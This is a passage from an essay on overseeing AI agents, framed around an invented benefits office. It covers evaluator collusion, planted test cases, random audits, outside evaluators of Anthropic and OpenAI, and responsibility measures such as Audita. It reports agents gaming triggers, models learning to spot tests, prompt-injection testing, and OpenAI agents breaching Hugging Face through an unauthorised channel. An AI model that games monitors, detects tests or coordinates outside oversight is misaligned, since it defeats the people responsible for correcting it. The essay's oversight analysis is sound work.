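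*Safety Cases* (2024) relies more on incentives. Its proposals include giving AI evaluators more to lose from collusion than they could gain, and making their goals less alike. This approach depends on developers understanding those goals correctly, and the paper acknowledges that systems far more capable than people might evade the incentives entirely. Human evaluators can also be swayed by threats. In a survey for the paper, 17% of 30 people said they would not report an AI system's misbehaviour if it had threatened to make them suffer later.

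Another proposal, in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), is to use overseer agents that have no stake in the reward of the agents they watch. Their developers would train them to find signs of coordination in outcomes such as prices or in messages between agents. Such an overseer would gain nothing by failing to report coordination, but it might raise false alarms if its score rose with every case it reported. Its developers would therefore need an independent way to confirm the reports.

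The invented office therefore can't separate the evaluator from the agent just by buying them from different companies. It should also ask what score each developer used, and whether the evaluator's score rises when the agent's proposals go through.

### The assistant that prepares the file

The caseworker bases her decision on what a component of the system writes on her screen. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. The caseworker has the formal authority to refuse a suspension, but if she reads only a summary, much of the real authority has passed to the assistant that wrote it and to the people who chose what to train it for.

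Suppose the office judges the assistant by how quickly caseworkers decide. In the invented back-pay case, a caseworker who reads only that the tax record confirms the income decides quickly. If the note also says that the payslip calls the money arrears, the caseworker phones the employer first. Training for speed would favour the shorter note. A checker that verified that note sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong, because every sentence in it is true.

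Aghion and Tirole describe a trade-off in which giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces their superior's control. An assistant that summarises files needs little initiative, so the office can restrict its authority without losing much. It could require every summary to list the last six months' income, the source of each figure and any conflicting documents. This is one of Tirole's impersonal rules. It would have exposed the back pay, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

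Tirole expected that principals who could not rely on their supervisors would bypass them and look for themselves. The caseworker could do the same by reading the full file for a random tenth of her 550 weekly cases. At 20 extra minutes each, the 55 files would take about 18 hours. If the assistant left out a decisive fact in one case in 20, she would find two or three such cases a week. The assistant must not receive any sign of which files she will open, or training could improve only the summaries of those files.

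### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues argue that approving each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing aggregate patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose anticipatory oversight, in which the principal, the person responsible for the agent, does much of the supervision before the agent starts and after it has finished. Real-time intervention is still possible, under conditions the principal has set in advance.

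The principal first writes a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, what it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it should escalate to a person. After the agent has worked for a while, the principal reads its trajectories against the agenda and revises the agenda where it fell short. This often reveals commitments that nobody had written down. The research-group leader may realise that students should come first only after seeing a week of declined requests.

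An agenda for the invented office might set the agent's purpose as stopping payments to people who no longer qualify. It might forbid deadlines shorter than 21 days and list as a consideration the risk of leaving someone without income because of a one-off payment. One trigger could send a case to a person whenever monthly income had more than doubled. That would have caught the case of the claimant with three months of back pay, and the caseworker would have known what to look for. Another trigger could alert senior managers when suspensions of any one kind of payment rose sharply. With that alert, New Zealand's social development ministry might have learned sooner about its suspended winter energy payments.

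Baum and colleagues identify four points at which the design can fail, and say who should answer for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers | Example in the invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal leaves something important out of the agenda | The principal | The agenda omits one-off payments |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The provider of the system | The software reduces "avoid hardship" to a minimum bank balance |
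| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda while it works | The provider | The agent suspends a payment despite a trigger |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the trajectories against the agenda | The principal, or the provider if the records are unusable | Managers file the weekly report unread |

Sorting failures this way is useful because they need different repairs. Better instructions won't help if the software can't represent them, and even software that can won't help if the managers never open the report. The allocation is less certain for the invented office, because Baum and colleagues cover only one person supervising one or more agents. They exclude institutions that act as principals, several people sharing oversight, and agents that negotiate with each other. An office with a supplier, a contractor and a chain of checkers needs an extension they have not yet written.

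Another objection is that the design creates an illusion of control. It produces agendas, inspection records and revision histories, which look like control whether or not anybody exercises it. An organisation could complete the paperwork and satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does.

They reply that the design can't prevent the illusion but makes it easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a compliance checklist, and reading whole trajectories is different from keeping records. The principal also remains answerable for harm, with or without fault, so completed paperwork is no defence. This reply is modest, and it works only if somebody outside the arrangement examines the documents. That person could check whether inspections ever change the agenda. If the office inspected trajectories every week for a year and revised nothing, either the agenda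 needed no changes or the inspections were a formality.

Even with a well-written agenda, a goal-directed agent can adapt to a fixed trigger. After the office set its trigger at a doubling of income, it might see a growing number of proposals in which the agent had calculated a rise just short of that. Each calculation might be defensible, and the cluster just below the trigger would show up only when someone plotted the proposals together. Inspections should therefore include that plot whenever the office adds or moves a trigger.

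Baum and colleagues have not tested their design, and they doubt that current systems can support it. The system would have to represent reasons and exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and apply revisions before the next inspection. In their view, the record of deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not yet met. They conclude that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively without meeting these conditions, organisations should wait to deploy such agents until effective oversight is possible.

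## Who checks the checkers?

Baum and colleagues' design works only if somebody outside it examines the documents, but that person may also be careless or have a reason to keep quiet. If the hypothetical benefits office hires an auditor to inspect its monitor, evaluator and caseworker, it may need a second auditor to inspect the first, and so on without end.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He took it from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement looks impossible, because nobody has an infinite supply of them. Hurwicz replied that people follow rules whenever breaking them is less attractive than keeping them, so the chain can stop at any guard who has his own reason to do the job.

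He described several such guards. Some are honest people with enough power or standing to discipline those below them. Voters can dismiss an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors, and they have a motive to because the inspectors are supposed to protect them. In one case he recounted, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting, probably because it would advance their careers and protect them from blame. Guards can also watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

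The circle works only if being watched makes a guard honest, a condition Hurwicz stated without explaining how it would be met. Three guards who all take bribes also form a circle, and none of them gains by reporting the others. Hurwicz conceded a similar point when he wrote that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying rules that everyone else breaks. The circle would also fail if all three guards were honest but had the same blind spot.

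Relying on the people affected assumes they can see the failure and act on it. A claimant in the invented office knows her payment has stopped and has a strong motive to complain. But she may not know that the suspension was wrong, she can't see payments the office wrongly continues, and she has no power to dismiss the evaluator's contractor. The sting assumes that exposure benefits the person who arranges it, but a manager who exposes a poor evaluator may have to explain why she bought it.

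Hurwicz called his evidence "casual empiricism". His examples show that guards can sometimes be kept honest without an endless chain of guards watching guards, but not how often. An office has to test its own guards to find out whether they are honest.

### Planted cases

The office could plant invented wrongful suspensions in the work of every checker, not only the caseworker's. If a checker's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a perfect score:

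- upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a checker catches all n planted cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Catching all of 300 planted cases therefore supports a claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and a claim of under 0.1% requires catching all of 3,000. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The formula treats every planted case as a separate trial. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But if the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the bound is about 4%. The attacks were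 also optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks optimised against the current models might succeed more often.

The bound also applies only to cases like the planted ones. Suppose the invented office plants 300 wrongful suspensions caused by typing errors, and the monitor catches them all. If one in five real wrongful suspensions comes from a one-off payment and the monitor misses half of those, its true miss rate is at least 10%. The office could still report a test result of "under 1%". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), considers it very difficult to learn much from such tests about other settings. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined auto mode in one such setting, using tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised.

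A perfect score means even less if the checker can recognise the tests. A planted claimant might have no earlier correspondence, or a file created that morning. A caseworker could notice this and take extra care. Developers who rewarded a model for its score on planted cases could unintentionally train it to recognise the same signs.

The office could reduce both problems by building its tests from old suspensions that claimants overturned on appeal, with new names and dates. It could then ask someone to sort planted files from real ones. If that person did no better than chance, the caseworker probably couldn't tell them apart either. A model might still detect a difference that people overlook, so the office should also train a simple program to sort the files.

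### Random audits of passed cases

Instead of planting cases, an auditor can draw a random sample of real decisions after the checkers have finished. But errors are rare among the cases that passed. The invented office's monitor clears 7,650 suspensions a week, of which 50 are wrongful, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two wrongful ones. From those two, the auditor could conclude only that the 7,650 included between about 6 and 180 wrongful suspensions.

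An auditor can find more errors with the same effort by sampling each stage separately. The evaluator clears 1,800 suspensions a week, of which 90 are wrongful, so a sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrongful ones. The caseworker's decisions may be worse. If she catches 39% of wrongful suspensions, she confirms about 220 of them and at most 190 sound ones, so a sample of 20 would contain about 11 errors. The office's audit excludes every case that a caseworker has decided, presumably because a person has already looked at it, and so it leaves out the group with the highest share of errors.

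Sampling also makes it practical to add more levels of checking. If the office's auditor reviews 500 decisions a week, a second auditor could re-check 25 of those reviews and a third could re-check one of the 25. The two extra levels add only about 5% to the work, but they provide little information. A week of 25 re-checks without an error supports only a claim that the first auditor's error rate is under 12%. The second auditor would need three months of re-checks without an error to lower that figure to 1%.

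The auditor still has to work out which decisions were wrong. In the back-pay case, that would mean phoning the employer or asking the claimant, which takes longer than making the original decision.

### Re-grading by a second party

When the correct answer is uncertain, an office can have a second party grade the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The office can also estimate how many errors both missed from the overlap between the errors each found, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations.

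Suppose two auditors each review the 1,800 suspensions that the evaluator cleared. The first finds 60 wrongful ones and the second finds 45, including 30 of the first auditor's 60. Since the second auditor found half of the first auditor's cases, she probably found about half of all the wrongful suspensions, which puts the total at about 90. Together they found 75, so both missed about 15. If the auditors tend to miss the same cases, however, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low.

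A model that grades another model's decisions can also share its bias. When Anthropic compared real sessions with and without auto mode, the result depended partly on a grading model's rating of how explicitly the user had asked for each action. If that model overestimates what users have consented to, as the auto mode classifier did in March, it would record some of the harm the classifier missed as requested by the user, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Anthropic could have tested for this by having people re-grade a sample, but its announcement mentions no such check.

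### Apollo's test of auto mode

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, an outside tester, checked Anthropic's auto mode classifier by planting artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations, and Anthropic repaired the classifier. Apollo then tested the repaired version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. This held-out set was needed to tell whether Anthropic had improved the classifier in general or had only blocked the attacks it knew about.

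On the held-out attacks, the repaired classifier caught about half of those it had missed before the repair, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined. If the held-out set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to nearly 8%, so the improvement on unseen attacks may have been slightly smaller than the combined improvement.

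The published evidence omits information that readers need to judge the result. Anthropic did not report the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. It also did not report the repaired classifier's false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier missed fewer attacks simply because it blocked more actions. The percentages come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) contains none and describes the pilot mainly as a way to develop the method.

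Apollo also sells a monitoring product for AI agents and used the same article to invite other developers to commission similar tests, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. It plans to repeat such tests when developers release new versions of their monitors. Each round will need new attacks, because a test set is no longer held out once the tester has discussed it with the developer.

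### What makes an outside evaluator independent

Apollo could do this work only because Anthropic cooperated, and most outside evaluators similarly depend on the companies they examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. An evaluator who can only query a finished model can measure what it does, but can't find out whether staff ignored a warning during training. For a pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage risks, METR (2025) also received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

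Giving outside testers more access also brings risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber tests run by two outside partners, partly because of how the tests were configured. This meant that someone also needed to check the outside testers' precautions.

Payment is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for evaluating companies' models, although the companies give it access and free use of the models. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators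 should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company, which can withdraw access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, though it stood by its conclusions. According to one reader's comment on the report, METR also conceded in a footnote that companies could have left the process without anyone knowing and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

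The right to publish gives an evaluator some influence even without formal power. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Readers would have had more trouble finding that weakness from Anthropic's report alone.

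Giving an evaluator the power to stop a release would increase its influence, but it would also share responsibility for every release it allowed, so it might hesitate to report a fault it had missed earlier. Financial auditors do not have this power. They can refuse to endorse a company's accounts, and investors and regulators decide how to respond.

### Who appoints the auditors in December 2026

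In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic has done more to carry out that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the missing text. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

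OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

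In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of the September promise. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read staff Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

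The White House accord of 29 September commits six companies to a similar arrangement, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor and must ensure that managers fix the problems. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method.

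An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for complying with it. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

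Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the results. It also says that developers must publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead says that the authorities receive a copy on request, in which case they may never ask for the report or read it.

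California passed two laws in September that concern AI auditors more than AI developers. SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, according to Senator McNerney's office. A state agency will oversee the framework and set requirements for the organizations' expertise and methods. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither account mentions anyone who must receive an auditor's report.

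| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public at the higher levels of access, with redactions | Voluntary, under way |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the public in part, with redactions | Voluntary, first pilots agreed |
| White House accord | Each company | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary |
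| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, the public in redacted form, and state authorities, automatically or on request | Compulsory from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to take part | No required recipient named | Voluntary from January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | No required recipient named | State register of auditors |

In every arrangement where somebody has to choose an auditor, the company under examination makes the choice.

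### Accountability or borrowed credibility

Supporters of these arrangements see them as a large improvement on companies evaluating themselves. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns a security-testing firm, calls METR's access exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies in the same article that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, and the public might mistake a check on a sample of its work for assurance about all of it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for regulators that can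 impose penalties.

METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers in public, but it can't impose consequences. For Bovens, it is enough that another body can impose them, so an outside evaluator adds accountability if its findings reach a body that has that power and is willing to use it. If the findings reach only the company, the evaluator may help it improve its systems, but the public learns little more than that an evaluator was involved.

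An independent auditor's approval can make a failing company look sound. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, which gave investors false confidence. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. It also created a public board, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors. The Act did not remove the conflict of interest, because companies still pay for their own audits.

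Some evidence suggests that such inspections help. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors were in countries that refused it entry. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

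By this standard, each of the AI arrangements lacks something different. The accord has a board committee like the one in company law, but no public inspector of auditors and no penalty for a company that leaves. Illinois will require audits and forbid the most obvious financial ties. California's register may come closest to supervising the auditors themselves. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the bill before it passed, describes a state agency managing reports of misconduct by auditors. But a register does little if developers don't have to hire auditors listed on it.

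The managers of the invented benefits office chose its auditor and decided which cases the audit would exclude, and they receive the only copy of the report. They could publish the report and let the national audit office choose the auditor and draw the sample. The sample would then include the cases that the caseworker had confirmed.

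## How can a decision be traced to the parts that produced it?

An auditor might establish that the invented benefits office wrongly suspended the claimant with back pay. That would not show whether the agent, the monitor, the evaluator or the caseworker caused the suspension, because a true account of each one's role places the responsibility on another. An inquiry needs records from the time of the decision and a method for using them to work out how much each part contributed.

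### What the record must hold

The right-hand column continues the invented case.

| What the record must hold | Entry in the back-pay case |
|---|---|
| The proposal and its grounds | Suspend, because the tax record puts this month's income above the limit |
| What each checker saw | Monitor: this month's income and earlier months'. Evaluator: the tax record. Caseworker: the agent's reason, the flag and the note, but no payslip |
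| Each verdict, with the version of the model, instructions or rules behind it | Flagged, graded as hard, confirmed |
| Who set the threshold | The manager who chose how large a rise in income triggers a flag |
| Who could have stopped the action | The evaluator and the caseworker |
| How long they had | For the caseworker, about ten minutes, with 550 cases in her weekly queue |

Most logs would contain the verdicts, but the other entries are easier to forget. Without a record of the caseworker's screen, nobody could tell whether she overlooked the payslip or never saw it. Without a record of the model's version, rerunning the file would prove little, because the supplier may have changed the model since. And if nobody recorded who set the threshold, the inquiry could trace the decision only to the parts that gave a verdict.

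Different organisations also have to be able to match their records of the same incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected Hugging Face. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. The invented office could avoid this problem by requiring its supplier and its contractor to use the same case number.

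Even a complete record would show what happened but not why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR separates the two. The facts include which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were running. Root-cause analysis covers whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

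In the back-pay case, the record would show that the agent mistook a single large payment for a monthly salary. The cause might be that its training files contained few one-off payments, or that its supplier had rewarded it for every suspension that took effect. Each cause would need a different fix. The supplier could start to tell them apart by changing one detail at a time, for example by labelling the payment as arrears and running the file again. Asking the agent to explain itself would be a weaker test, because the explanation would come from the same system that made the mistake.

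Whoever holds the records can also limit how far back an inquiry looks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The METR team's summary gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when agents were already communicating in unexpected ways through a program called Artifactory, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

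### The degree of responsibility

Once investigators know who gave which verdict, they can assess how close each verdict came to deciding the outcome. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different if that verdict alone had changed. This test fails when several parties agree. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any single vote would not change the result, so under this test no voter was a cause of the victory.

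Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how much else would have to change first. They define the degree of responsibility as:

- 1 ÷ (k + 1)

A component's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before its verdict would have decided the outcome. If no such changes exist, the degree is zero. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter's degree is 1.

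Suppose the office uses three checkers that each approve or reject a suspension. The table gives the degree of responsibility of each checker that approved.

| Approvals needed to suspend | All three approve | Exactly two approve |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | No suspension |

When all three checkers approve, each one's degree of responsibility ranges from 1/3 to 1 depending on the voting rule, even though the checkers do the same thing under every rule. The degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total, so under unanimity all three checkers can each have a degree of 1.

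The office's cascade works more like unanimity. In the back-pay case, the suspension would not have happened if the agent had not proposed it, if the evaluator had graded it unsound, or if the caseworker had refused it. Each of the three therefore has a degree of 1. The monitor's flag has a degree of zero, since without it the suspension would have taken effect at once. On this measure, the earlier checks do not make the caseworker's part any smaller.

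Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to judge how well a system tolerates faults. If all three checkers reject a wrongful suspension and one rejection is enough to stop it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for stopping it, and the office could have stopped it without any two of them. If a fourth checker also rejected it, each would have a degree of 1/4. But if all four approved a wrongful suspension, each would still have a degree of 1. Extra checkers with a veto therefore make the office less dependent on any one of them without reducing anyone's responsibility for a case they all approve.

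Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, covers experiments in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group. It reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their answers better than the simple test did. This supports the measure as a description of people's judgements, but those judgements may be unfair.

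Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter definition, under which a party is responsible only if it could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have saved him alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a responsibility of 1/2.

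An office might want every decision to have exactly one responsible party under the stricter definition. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study this requirement for parties who act in turn and know what the others have done. They prove that with two parties, one must be able to impose any outcome, and that with more, the earlier steps can only select the party who then decides alone. The office could let the monitor and evaluator choose which caseworker receives a file, but the evaluator could no longer stop a suspension, and the claimant would lose that protection.

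### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their degree of responsibility, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. They account for knowledge separately with a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility a person would have across the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten rifles equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

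If the caseworker believed that one proposed suspension in 20 was wrong, which is the rate across all the agent's proposals, her degree of blame for the claimant's lost payment would be 0.05. But about 65% of the proposals that reach her are wrong, and if she had known that, her degree of blame would have been 0.65. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may consider what someone should have known, which here depends on whether anyone had told her the higher rate or she could have found it out.

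The measure also does not account for authority. It counts the caseworker's refusal as a possible change even if her manager would have punished her for it. The record must therefore include what she could do in practice as well as the options on her screen.

The manager who designed the chain has no degree of responsibility, because the calculation takes the rules as given and he cast no vote. An investigator could add his choices to the model. If the caseworker would have refused after seeing the payslip, the manager's decision to leave payslips off her screen also gets a degree of 1. The formula can therefore cover designers, but only if the person who draws up the model includes them. Someone who works for the manager may have a reason to leave him out.

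### Audita

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) build a system for this kind of inquiry around the same measure. They designed it mainly for groups of AI agents and robots, where the machine's vendor, the software provider and the factory operator may each blame the others and dispute the logs.

In Audita, every agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key. Each message also lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have. Audita seals the messages into a record that the parties can check but cannot alter without detection. It also records omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to send a stop command that the rules required.

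After an accident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then calculates a degree of responsibility for each remaining cause and reruns the events without it. If the accident still happens, Audita does not report that cause. Finally, it checks whether each party broke a duty that the operator had written down in advance. A party is culpable only if it helped to cause the harm and broke a duty.

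The second condition matters because someone can manipulate the first. In 600 simulated incidents, Du and Chen had an attacker arrange events so that a rule-following agent became a real cause of the harm. That agent's degree of responsibility was 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable.

Du and Chen also tested Audita on a group of language models that solved school mathematics problems together. They measured the total gap between the degrees of responsibility that each method reported and the correct ones. The average gap was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 138 of 145 failures, the correct answer involved two parties, the model that made the mistake and the one whose duty was to combine the answers properly, so a method that names one culprit could not have done well. But Du and Chen derived the correct answers from the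 same measure and duties that Audita uses, so the test can't show that Audita's way of assigning responsibility is right.

A second set of tests simulated robot accidents with structures taken from public accident records. Audita named nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit. The language models named somebody every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. An organisation that asks a model to read its logs and find the culprit will probably get a name even when there is no culprit.

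Whoever writes the duties decides much of the inquiry's result in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the invented office, the caseworker complied if her duty was to decide on the information shown to her, but not if it was to open the payslip whenever income has more than doubled.

Audita can also test a cause exactly only if every component can run again in the same state, a condition the office could not easily meet. A supplier's online model may produce a different output each time, in which case repeated runs give only a probability, and nobody can return the caseworker to the same state. In an outside test on 184 fixed logs, which allowed no reruns, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the language models.

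Audita also covers only what passes through its own channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside that channel, Audita could no longer trace part of the responsibility. This is a realistic weakness, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Because Audita starts from a single harmful event, it also can't handle harm that builds up gradually, such as the harm from the AI secretary's many reasonable refusals to meet students.

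### From traces to remedies

A record that satisfies an engineer may still be useless to the claimant. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that as people stop watching an agent's every step, checking moves into the software around it, which mostly serves the people who build it. Those controls provide accountability only when users, auditors and affected people can connect them to whoever authorised the action, the evidence for it and a way to put it right.

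Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, of which 46 were research papers, and counted how many clearly described each feature.

| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to repair the effects | 2 |
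| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

These figures describe publications, so they can't show how many agents lack such controls. A research paper has little reason to explain a company's complaints procedure, and many more documents mentioned these features vaguely, including 40 that partly described checkpoints. One person also did most of the coding, and nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. The counts do show that an outsider can usually learn what an agent can do, but seldom how to contest what it does.

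Shi and DiFranzo propose following one action from start to finish. An outsider should be able to find out who authorised it, which step caused the consequence, what evidence connects the request to that step, and where someone could have stopped it. They should also be able to find out what independent evidence a checker used, how to repair the effect, and who will review a complaint. A control can exist and still fail this test. For instance, if the caseworker's approval came after the payment had stopped, it would appear in the log even though it came too late to protect anyone.

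Different people need different parts of the same record. The office's engineers need the full sequence of tool calls, and its auditor needs the versions and thresholds. The claimant needs a case number, the income figure the office used and its source, and the name of the unit that must review her complaint. If her suspension letter stated the figure, she could see that the office had mistaken three months' pay for one.

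### Cost, surveillance and unread logs

Records of a decision as simple as a suspension can take up little storage. Audita's records took up 118 kilobytes per simulated incident. At that size, the office's 10,000 weekly proposals would need about 1.2 gigabytes a week, or roughly 61 gigabytes a year. An agent that reads long documents and writes out its reasoning, as in Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank, would produce far more. To save space, the office could store a reference to each document with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and keep full records only for actions that affect somebody.

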